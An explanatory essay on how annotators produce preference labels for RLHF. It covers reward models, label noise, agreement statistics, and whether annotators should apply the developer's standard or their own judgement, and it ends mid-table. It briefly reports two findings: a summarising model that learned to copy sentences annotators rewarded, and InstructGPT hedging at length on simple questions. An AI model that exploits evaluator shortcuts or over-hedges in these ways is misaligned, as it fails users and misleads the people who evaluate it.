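# Instructing human annotators who produce preference labels for language model training

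## What preference annotators do and how their labels are checked

Preference annotators (some companies call them labelers or raters) read two answers that a language model has written to the same prompt and record which one is better. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to train the model towards the kind of answer that annotators chose.

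Preference labelling is used in a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that a designer has specified beforehand. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that specifying the reward is hard when nobody can define or measure success. For example, there is no formula for a tactful letter, but people can often say which of two attempts is better, even if they couldn't write the letter themselves. RLHF builds the reward from such comparisons.

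### The task from the annotator's seat

For each item, an annotator sees a prompt and two answers. In one item from MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and opens with a numbered list of factors to consider, starting with style. The other is 53 words long and opens by saying that the choice depends on personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as an example of annotators disagreeing over length.

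Four people judged each pair of answers in MultiPref. They could prefer either answer or declare a tie, and anyone with a preference also marked it as slight or significant. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from the strength of preferences, two of the four were experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers. All four also compared the answers separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. About 26% of the overall labels were ties.

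Other projects don't allow ties. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. Annotators could avoid choosing only by declaring both answers invalid. The team wanted them to commit to a preference and look more closely at small differences. Each annotator also wrote a justification for the choice.

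Annotators learn what to judge and how to decide from written guidelines. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines rank following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting, and clarity. Annotators should choose "much better" for cases such as a correct answer beside an incorrect one, and "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of personal preference. If the two answers are tied in every other respect, they should prefer the shorter one.

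These rules do not settle the necklace pair. Suppose that an annotator finds no factual error in either answer and thinks that both address the question. The long answer arguably has better formatting because it uses a numbered list. The short one may be clearer, since annotators should penalise unnecessary verbosity, but the dispute is over whether the long answer's three hundred extra words are unnecessary. Formatting ranks above clarity, so an annotator who reads the rules literally could pick the long answer. One who sees no real difference in formatting or clarity would use the tie-break and pick the short answer. A worked example in the guidelines makes the choice even less clear. The guidelines rate the much longer of two correct explanations of photosynthesis as slightly better, partly because it gives additional facts.

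The ban on ties also changes what a label means. An annotator with no preference between the necklace answers records a tie in MultiPref, but records a slight preference for the short answer under the NVIDIA rules. If the developer then keeps only which answer won and which lost, that label is identical to one from an annotator who actually prefers shorter answers.

Labs normally keep their instructions to annotators private, according to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF. The instructions for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, were one of the first public examples, but OpenAI later deleted them.

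### From labels to a reward model

Most developers put a second model between the annotator and the language model. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward. To fit it to preference labels, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 0.90. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards leaves the probability the same.

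At the start of training, the reward model's scores mean little. For each label, the training program computes the probability the model gave to the recorded winner and adjusts the model to raise it. The adjustment is large when the model scored the loser higher and small when it already scored the winner much higher. Over many labels, the gaps between scores settle roughly where the predicted probabilities match how often each answer was recorded as the winner. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that earn high rewards. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) explains that the standard form of this method uses the same formula.

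The plain formula doesn't account for the strength of a preference, and Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone reduces the labels to chosen and rejected. Wang and colleagues instead tried weighting each pair in training by the stated strength, so that a "much better" counted three times as much as a "slightly better". Their reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models favour the better answer. A model trained without the strengths scored 91.5, so the gain was modest, and it was measured on only one benchmark.

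Lambert observes that the one number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the effects of the annotator's culture and the on-screen interface. A label for the short necklace answer does not show whether the annotator valued its brevity, its candour or the absence of a list. The reward model can learn only the patterns that recur across many such labels.

### What errors do to the reward

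Let A be the short necklace answer, and suppose that annotators who never slipped would choose it in 90% of comparisons. The gap that reproduces 0.90 is ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2. Now let 20% of the labels flip at random, because people tire, misread or click the wrong box. The short answer keeps four-fifths of its own wins and picks up one-fifth of its rival's:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

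The gap that reproduces 0.74 is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. One label in five has gone wrong, and more than half of the reward gap has gone with it. (No real project collects enough labels on one pair to measure a share of 0.74. The sum describes what happens on average across many similar pairs.)

Random flips do not reverse the order of the two answers unless more than half of the labels flip, but they pull each answer's share of the labels towards one half, which shrinks the measured gap between them. If 20% of labels flip, even a unanimous preference would come out as 0.80, a gap of about 1.4 in log-odds, so overwhelming differences look much like moderate ones.

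Errors that annotators share are worse than independent ones. If half of the annotators always ticked the longer answer without reading, the short answer would win only 45% of the comparisons, and the reward model would rank the two answers in the wrong order. More labels from the same people would only make the 45% estimate more precise, so the ranking would stay wrong.

A recorded share of 0.74 can also arise without errors. If four-fifths of the annotators like brief answers and choose the short one with probability 0.90, and the rest like detail and choose the short one with probability 0.10, the share is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10, the same sum as before. It is therefore impossible to tell from the pooled labels whether annotators were careless or had different preferences. Khorasani and colleagues describe a related, more general limit. In their model, each prompt has its own noise level,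 and the probability of a choice depends on the reward gap divided by that noise. Doubling both leaves every probability unchanged, so a share of 0.74 is equally consistent with a small difference that people judged carefully and a large one that they judged badly.

The usual remedy for noise is to ask several people and take the majority. With three independent annotators, a share of 0.74 among individuals becomes about 0.83 among majority verdicts, and the gap recovers to 1.6. This corrects the labels if the dissenting 26% were mistakes, but if they came from people who like detail, it underrepresents a real preference. Telling the two apart requires knowing who gave each label and how the same person labels the pair a second time, which pooled labels don't show. Someone who made a mistake will probably choose differently the second time, while someone who likes long answers will probably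 choose the long one again. Even records of who gave each label can be hard to get. The public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 held only merged labels until Zhang and colleagues released the individual ones with the help of the datasets' creators.

### Agreement and its limits

The most common check on labels is to give the same items to more than one annotator and compare. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand and also easy to inflate, because two people who never read the answers will still agree some of the time. Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced, corrects for this:

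kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two annotators agree on 80% of items and each picks each label half the time, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60. If they still agree on 80% of items but both pick one of the labels 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68. Kappa then drops to 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, because chance accounts for more of the agreement. Preference labels tend to resemble the balanced case if the order of the answers varies. Lopsided labels are more typical of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer is dangerous, where nearly every item gets a no.

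Published kappas for preference data vary widely, and much of the variation comes from what researchers removed before calculating them. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues take the unusual step of reporting kappa before and after each removal. Their kappa is weighted, so opposite verdicts of "much better" count far more heavily than opposite verdicts of "slightly better". On the raw labels, kappa was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar labels for each item and dropped the 10% of items on which even those three lay far apart. It reached 0.878 after they also dropped the items whose average label rounded to zero, about another 22%.

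The final figure is a fair description of the labels used in training, but a poor guide to how well annotators agreed before filtering, because the filter selects for agreement. If two annotators slightly preferred the short necklace answer and a third slightly preferred the long one, the average would round to zero and the pair would not be used to train the reward model. MultiPref gives an idea of agreement without the filter. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 there, and annotators preferred different answers in about 39% of the pairs, often because of things such as length or an ambiguous prompt.

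Both statistics measure reliability, which is how consistently an item gets the same label, whether from the same person or from different people. Validity is how well a label records what it is meant to record, and even perfect agreement cannot establish it. Four annotators who all chose the longer answer on sight would agree perfectly, but their labels would contain no information about which answer helps a person buying a necklace. Low reliability does limit validity, at least where there is one right label, because labels that change at random cannot consistently match it.

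*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the NVIDIA dataset, reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 after filtering. Labels clustered around "better" in the parts of the data that one vendor handled, but around the middle of the scale in the multilingual part, which a different vendor handled. The team suspects that the first vendor may have trained its annotators, explicitly or otherwise, to give stronger judgements. It also allows that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers were closer in quality. If the training is the cause, the stated strength partly reflects how the vendor trained its annotators, and annotators within each vendor could still agree well with one another.

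Projects try to prevent such problems by calibrating their annotators, but "calibration" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Calibration to a standard means bringing annotators' labels into line with reference labels through practice, feedback or discussion, often using gold questions, which are items labeled in advance. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, uses the word in roughly this sense. It describes a typical six-week vendor contract in which the first weeks go to calibration and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

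Confidence calibration is how closely annotators' stated confidence matches how often they are right. When well-calibrated annotators say they are 90% sure of a set of labels, about 90% of those labels are correct or, where there is no right answer to check against, match other annotators' labels. An annotator can match the reference labels on 95% of items and still be badly calibrated by claiming certainty every time. Confidence is also different from strength of preference, since an annotator can be certain that one response is only slightly better than another.

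### Who does the work now

Early datasets relied heavily on crowdworkers and volunteers, while more recent ones lean towards specialists. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The vendor Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and programming prompts, and the company Translated supplied those for thirteen languages other than English. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for the scientific prompts and work experience in software engineering for the programming ones. Annotators in the United States made up 57% of the general pool but only 25% of the programming pool, where India and Egypt together accounted for another 35%. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

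Developers no longer rely only on people for labels. They can do without human judgement where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, and models now supply many of the remaining labels. Wang and colleagues argue that people are still needed for tasks whose results can't be checked mechanically, such as writing an engaging story. They also noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest models. Some methods limit the amount of human labelling. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), for example, has a language model label the data first and sends only selected cases to people. Lambert acknowledges that the share of human preference data behind the latest commercial models is not public. Besides comparing answers, paid experts write prompts and work on tasks at the edge of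 what models can do.

### Whose standard

Instructions to annotators vary in how much they ask for personal preference and how much they ask for judgment against a standard. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample document from a company that supplies annotators, gives the purpose of the work as finding out "which type of responses people prefer to see from the model, and why", which sounds like a request for opinions. A few lines later, it explains that meeting human expectations means giving helpful, accurate and safe responses, which sounds more like a standard. NVIDIA's guidelines set a standard from the start, with criteria in order of priority, but leave room for personal preference where the difference between responses is small.

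The ambiguity is usually harmless, because most people and most guidelines favour a correct answer over a wrong one. It matters for pairs like the necklace answers. An annotator might prefer the 356-word answer herself but suspect that most users would not, while her guidelines favour the shorter answer in a tie. Lambert lists as an open question in the field whether annotators in this position follow their instructions or their own values. A project can train the annotator, test her with gold questions and compute kappa on her labels, but it cannot tell whether a particular label is a mistake until someone decides whether it should record her standard, the users' or the developer's.

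## The view that annotators should be taught the developer's standard

On this view, the developer should decide what counts as a better answer, write the decision down and teach annotators to apply it, because the developer will release the model and have to answer for how it behaves. An annotator who likes the long answer about the necklace should still choose the short one if her guidelines favour it.

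Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, named this approach prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies the one standard set out in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own views. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general and argue that a project should choose one based on how it will use the labels. Someone who studies what people find hateful needs a range of opinions, while a moderation team at a social media company needs a model that applies the company's policy, even if many users would draw the line elsewhere. A project that never chooses gets labels that mix personal opinions with half-applied rules and so serve neither purpose well.

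A company that trains a chatbot looks more like the moderation team. If it wants the model to keep simple answers short or avoid guessing at a diagnosis, it can't rely on its annotators' own preferences.

Another practical argument is that a single standard makes errors easier to detect. If annotators report their own views, mistakes are hard to tell from honest differences. If they are all supposed to apply one standard, a disagreement always means that something needs fixing, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear or incomplete.

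The most attractive argument for this view is accountability. People can read a written standard, challenge it and propose alternatives, which they can't do when the standard exists only in the habits of a few dozen contractors. But outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues mention the 300 pages of rules that Facebook's moderators used, which became public in 2021 because a whistleblower shared them. AI labs normally keep their instructions private too, as Lambert observes, although a private standard can still make a model consistent.

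### How OpenAI came to teach its standard

OpenAI's early projects show why a developer might come to hold this view. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators from Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. Their written instructions, which were a few lines long, described a good summary of a Reddit post as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that included information that wasn't in the post.

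The researchers also supplied about a hundred comparisons that they had labelled themselves. Scale taught the task to a few trusted annotators, turned the items those annotators agreed on into test questions, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Most annotators therefore received the researchers' standard indirectly.

The researchers checked the results by labelling a sample of the items themselves. A researcher and an annotator picked the same output 44% of the time for cheerful continuations and 38% of the time for Reddit summaries, each with a margin of five points. Picking at random among the four options would give 25% agreement. Two researchers agreed with each other 62% and 61% of the time. Two annotators agreed 38% and 46% of the time, according to the paper's detailed breakdown, although its main text gives those figures for agreement between researchers and annotators.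 On summaries, annotators agreed with one another somewhat more often than they agreed with the researchers, which suggests that they shared an idea of a good summary that the researchers did not hold.

The trained models had learned to copy. The main summarising model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. They concluded that the annotators had evaluated a different kind of quality from the one the team wanted.

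The annotators do not seem entirely to blame. The instructions included a rule to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, so an annotator who chose an accurate copied sentence had followed them as written. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the disagreement may have exposed a gap in the guidelines as much as a failure to apply them.

A year later, the same group tried again with much closer supervision. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) defined the goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and explained that they hired annotators because they had little capacity to do the comparisons themselves. This is an unusually pure form of the view, in which the annotator stands in for a researcher who is short of time.

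The team first compared many summaries itself and discussed disagreements with a few annotators, then drafted instructions for a larger group. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of items. On some comparisons, they saw which summary the researchers had chosen, and why, immediately after making their own choice. The team kept annotators who met minimum thresholds for speed and agreement. During the main work, 10–20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the annotators involved. Annotators could also raise difficult cases in a chat room, at office hours or, occasionally, on a video call.

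On one subset of the data, annotators now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, give or take two points, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take four. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because annotators now chose between two summaries and random picking would give 50%. The kappa formula puts the projects on a more equal footing, if one assumes that each option is equally likely by chance:

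| Project and task | Chance | Researcher and annotator | Corrected for chance | Two researchers | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful continuations | 25% | 44% | 0.25 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 25% | 38% | 0.17 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 50% | 77% | 0.54 | 73% | 0.46 |

Agreement between researchers barely moved, at a little under 0.5 throughout. Agreement between researchers and annotators rose from 0.17 to 0.54 on summaries, or from far below the researchers' own level to about the same level. (The margins are too wide to say that annotators had overtaken the researchers.)

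That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that teaching caused it. The team changed the instructions, the feedback, the contact with annotators and its data collection at the same time. It also dismissed the weakest performers, so some of the agreement reflects who was left, although excluding the labels of workers with poor agreement did not improve the reward model. And the 77% covers only comparisons on which both people had a preference. Suppose, for example, that at least one person had no preference on one comparison in five, and that the two would have agreed on half of those if forced to choose. The overall figure would be 0.80 × 77 + 0.20 × 50, or about 72%. To judge how well annotators apply a standard, a reader needs to know how many items a project excluded before calculating the rate.

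The written part of the standard was also rather thin. It listed six qualities of a good summary, with those near the top counting for more: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. It then stated that there were no fixed rules for trading one quality against another, and that annotators would learn how to do this through practice and feedback. Outsiders could read only the written part, not what annotators learned from the researchers' corrections.

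### The InstructGPT instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to judge InstructGPT's answers to almost any request, including offensive or delicate ones. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers by quality and wrote replies to prompts that called for tact. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average grade of six out of seven on the replies. They also asked each candidate for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text. Successful candidates then went through onboarding, worked from detailed instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

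The published instructions ask annotators to check that an output is helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful output follows the user's intention, answers the question that the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble. A truthful one invents nothing and corrects a false premise in the question. A harmless one avoids physical, psychological and social harm, which includes bad real-world advice. Since these aims can conflict, the instructions add rules for trading them off. In paraphrase:

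- In most cases, rate the more truthful and harmless output above the more helpful one.
- Do the opposite if one output is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a high-stakes area such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications.
- If two outputs are about equally helpful but are untruthful or harmful in different ways, rank lower the one that is more likely to harm the end user. If the task doesn't make this clear, mark a tie.
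- In a borderline case, ask which output you would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help you with the task.

Suppose a user wants a plan for a weekend in Lisbon, and one answer is detailed but gets a museum's closing time wrong by a quarter of an hour, while the other is accurate but too vague to help much. The exception applies, so annotators should prefer the detailed answer. They should prefer the accurate one if the user had asked about a drug and the small error concerned the dose, because the exception would not apply. Two annotators who had never discussed either case could plausibly reach the same verdicts from the text alone, whereas the same could not be said of annotators working from the six qualities in the summarising project.

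The rule for borderline cases is stranger because annotators are supposed to decide by what they would rather receive themselves. In the hardest cases, the developer's standard therefore relies on the personal preference it was supposed to replace.

OpenAI gave these instructions to annotators for the final evaluations. While they were labelling the training data, it asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they wanted to leave some difficult design decisions for later, such as when a model should refuse a request, since different applications carry different risks. The reward model therefore learned from a different order of priorities than the one OpenAI used to judge the finished language model. Someone who read only the published excerpt would get the training standard wrong. However, people can criticise the choice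 only because OpenAI disclosed it, which supports the accountability argument.

The effect of screening on agreement is unclear. Annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have judged different outputs, so the comparison doesn't establish that screening lowered agreement, but it gives no sign that screening raised it. Annotators' belief that the instructions are clear is also a poor guide to whether they will agree. All 19 who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, more than half of them strongly, yet the annotators who produced the training data still differed on over a quarter of comparisons.

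InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length when a simple question had a fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, but they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, it still supports the case for written standards, because the team could trace a fault to a particular instruction and change it.

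### An experiment with and without guidelines

None of these projects gave the same items to people with and without detailed instructions. Röttger and colleagues did, but for hate speech labels rather than preference labels. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, in the same order. Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose difficult posts, using only posts whose three annotators in an earlier project had split two to one.

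The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" with instructions to ignore what other people might think. The prescriptive group answered the question "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with a link to detailed guidelines and instructions to put their own feelings aside. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group or its members.

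Two people in the descriptive group agreed on 73.9% of posts on average, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.20. The prescriptive group reached 93.7% and a kappa of 0.78. The control group reached 72.5% and 0.15, and its members disagreed on much the same posts as the descriptive group did. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction fall back on their own views, even when the question sounds objective.

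That seems the natural reading, but the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the guidelines. The control group's prompt also left out the request to disregard personal feelings, so the prescriptive group differed from it in two ways. It would be surprising, though, if that one extra sentence accounted for a jump from 0.15 to 0.78.

What the experiment establishes is that guidelines can make people conform. Whether the labels were correct is another matter.

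A little arithmetic brings this out. Agreement of 93.7% and a kappa of 0.78 imply that chance agreement, c, was about 0.71:

(0.937 − c) / (1 − c) = 0.78

Chance agreement is that high when about 83% of labels fall on one side. In the earlier project, majority votes divided the same posts evenly, with 100 on each side. At least a third of the prescriptive group's labels must therefore contradict the earlier majority. The other two groups' labels were nearly as lopsided, with around 80% on one side, so the guidelines probably did not cause most of the shift. If the posts have correct labels, the earlier majority, the new annotators, or both were wrong about many of them, and a kappa of 0.78 doesn't establish which.

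On the prescriptive view, a label is correct if it matches the standard, and whether the standard is a good one is a question for the people who wrote it and their critics. Annotators could still agree with one another because they all misread a guideline in the same way. To rule that out, a project has to compare their labels with those of someone who knows what the guideline was meant to require, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

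### Writing a guideline

A guideline for preference labels needs criteria, an order of priority among them and a rule for ties. Röttger and colleagues add that it should explain, with examples, how to decide between labels, and that the people who write it need to know both the subject and the data. They expect several rounds of revision as annotators run into unforeseen cases.

The order of priority needs particular care because it can be strict or weighted. In a strict order, a lower criterion matters only when the answers are equal on every higher one, while in a weighted order, a large advantage on a lower criterion can outweigh a small disadvantage on a higher one. The summarising project used weights without stating them. The InstructGPT rules are nearly strict, with an exception for large gains in helpfulness. An annotator who follows NVIDIA's guidelines and picks the long necklace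 answer because of its numbered list is treating the guidelines' order as strict.

For questions like the one about the necklace, a developer who wants short answers without sacrificing useful ones might write this:

1. If only one answer contains a factual error that could change what the user buys, choose the other answer.
2. Otherwise, choose the answer that gives the user a way to decide. "Look at the jewellery she already wears" counts. "It depends on her taste" doesn't count on its own.
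3. If both answers pass rule 2, choose the shorter one, unless the longer one adds a consideration that could change the decision. Ignore headings and lists.
4. If you still can't choose, record a tie.
5. Write down the number of the rule that decided your label and the words in the answer that it turned on.

Annotators must apply the rules in order. The short necklace answer opens by saying that the choice depends on personal preference. If it stopped there, it would fail rule 2, and annotators would prefer the long answer. If it also suggested checking what the recipient usually wears, it would pass, and annotators would move on to rule 3. They could still disagree about whether a remark on durability could change anyone's decision, but that question is much narrower than which answer is better, and the developer could settle it by adding an example. Someone who thinks that people buying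 gifts want plenty of detail could object to rule 3 specifically.

Rule 5 draws on Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), whose *Let Guidelines Guide You* proposes guideline-centred annotation. An ordinary label shows what the annotator decided but not which guideline led to that decision. In guideline-centred annotation, annotators mark which guidelines apply to an item, and the researchers convert those marks into final labels by a fixed rule. If the researchers later want a different set of labels from the same guidelines, they can change the rule without paying for new annotation.

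Ruggeri and colleagues tried this with four annotators, 200 sentences from news articles and 12 guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. One pair of annotators labeled the sentences as usual, and the other pair marked which guidelines applied to each sentence. The two annotators in the second pair chose different guidelines from each other for 115 sentences, but for 66 of these their choices led to the same label. Those 66 would have counted as agreement if only the labels had been compared. The first pair said that as the study went on, they relied less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria, and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have learned the guidelines by then, but it is impossible to tell from their labels.

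The extra information increased the time for a batch of 100 sentences from about 60 minutes with the old method to about 150 with the new one. Agreement on the final labels was slightly lower with the new method in both batches. With two people in each pair, these results are only a first indication.

The method also loses a safeguard when it is applied to preference labels. Ruggeri and colleagues hide the final labels because annotators who can see them may pick a label first and then look for a guideline to justify it. In their study, each guideline led to one label. A rule about length can favour either necklace answer, so an annotator who applies it has to know which answer it favours. Rule 5 therefore can't prevent her from choosing an answer first and finding a reason afterwards. The written justifications that NVIDIA collected for HelpSteer2-Preference have the same weakness. Still,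 a reviewer can check a reason against the answer even if the annotator made it up afterwards, which isn't possible with a bare label.

### The objection that rules need interpreting

A critic may say that all this underestimates how much annotators must decide for themselves. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude annotators have in judging which output is better. It compares annotators to judges, who also apply general principles to cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee. Unlike judges, though, annotators usually just select an output, without giving reasons, following precedents or facing appeals.

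Buyl and colleagues sort pairs of answers into three kinds: consensus, where at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other; conflict, where two principles favour different answers; and indifference, where no principle favours either. Annotators have no discretion in a consensus, but in the other two cases the principles don't determine the label, so annotators have to use their own judgement.

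To see how often each situation arises, the team applied 21 principles from an earlier project to two public safety datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They used GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. Where they agreed, the human labels went against them in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF, and in 14.4% of cases for the general preference labels in PKU-SafeRLHF.

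The 28.9% figure comes from annotators who had not been taught these principles, so it isn't evidence that teaching fails. Buyl and colleagues note that Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The measurement also depends on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. When the team tested other models as annotators on the same data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%, while GPT-4o's labels almost never conflicted with its own interpretations. Some of the human "errors" may therefore be reasonable differences over what a principle means. A defender of taught standards could even cite the result as support, since it shows how far labels can stray from principles that annotators have never seen.

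The conflicts are a more serious problem, because better teaching would not remove them. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces indifference but will probably create more conflicts, while making principles narrower reduces conflicts but may leave more cases that no principle covers. On this account, a developer can change where discretion is needed but can't eliminate it.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, reaches a similar conclusion through hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. Stating a principle doesn't settle which features of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle or how much weight it has against others. Someone has to make those judgements, and they may enter through the annotators' instructions, the rules for ties, the way a project combines labels or some later stage of training. A dataset can then appear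 to follow the stated principles even though its labels depend on judgements that came from outside those principles and that nobody can recover from the labels. The argument is philosophical, and its evidence about annotation comes from Buyl and colleagues, so it adds no new empirical evidence.

The arguments in both papers are strongest against a developer who publishes only a list of values. Annotators can't work out what to do about the Lisbon itinerary from "be helpful" and "avoid harm", but they can from the InstructGPT rules, which specify when a gain in helpfulness is large enough to excuse a small error, depending on the kind of task. A detailed guideline settles many conflicts in advance, and the jump in Röttger's experiment from a short definition to full guidelines suggests that such detail really affects how people label.

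Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines always have gaps, that annotators must fill these with their own judgement, and that implicit biases can survive even explicit instructions. They therefore recommend a diverse group of annotators, even when the project wants only one standard. So the view is defensible in a modest form, which holds that the developer should settle as much as it can in writing and keep track of who settles the rest and how.

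Razeghi asks for a record of why one principle prevailed over another, much like a judge's opinion. In the OpenAI projects, much of that reasoning appeared in the chat room. Suppose an annotator had asked there whether a remark about durability justifies making an answer about necklaces longer, and a researcher had said no. Everyone who saw the reply would have treated it as part of the standard. Unless the developer adds such rulings to the guidelines and publishes them, the standard that outsiders can read will gradually diverge from the one that annotators apply.

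## The view that annotators should be asked for their own judgement

On a rival view, where reasonable people differ, annotators should report their own judgement and the developer should not teach them a different one. For example, a researcher who tells annotators that a remark about a necklace's durability doesn't justify a longer answer has settled what the developer wants. But people who buy necklaces may want something else, and the researcher has no special insight into that.

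The simplest argument for this view is that telling annotators what to prefer removes information that their own judgement would have provided. Suppose a developer wants to know how many users prefer short answers to questions about gifts, but its guidelines tell annotators to choose the shorter answer in a tie. The labels will favour short answers whatever users want, so the developer will have paid annotators to repeat its own rule instead of giving their judgement.

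The argument is stronger for questions that have no agreed answer. A developer can write a gold question about the capital of France without taking a side, but not one about whether abortion is wrong. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people which qualities matter in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 on a scale from 0 to 100. Alignment with values averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

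Labels on contested questions also depend on who gives them. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic. They also cite a study across eight countries in which people disagreed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit language is but agreed about support for mass murder. Descriptive annotation can separate contested items from clear ones, whereas training everyone to give the same answer hides the difference.

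Finally, a developer that teaches annotators its own taste passes that taste on to everyone who uses the model. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites the critic Varshney, who calls the result moral universalism because developers present values from their own situation as if they applied to the whole world.

### Three roles for annotators

An annotator's "own judgement" could matter to a developer for several reasons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles that annotators can play:

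- **Extension.** Annotators judge as the developer would if it had time to label everything itself. The developer can overrule any label it thinks is wrong. Coyne puts InstructGPT and OpenAI's summarising projects here.
- **Evidence.** Annotators give the developer a reason to believe something. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or it may be what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive.
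- **Authority.** Annotators help to decide how the model should behave because they represent the public. Their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if it thinks they are mistaken.

In Coyne's view, authority over an AI company would belong to a group that the developer had chosen at random or to match the population, and the developer would have to consent to that authority. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature, and doesn't claim that a lone contractor has any authority over the company.

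Each role calls for a different project:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold questions and agreement | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement | Usually by majority |
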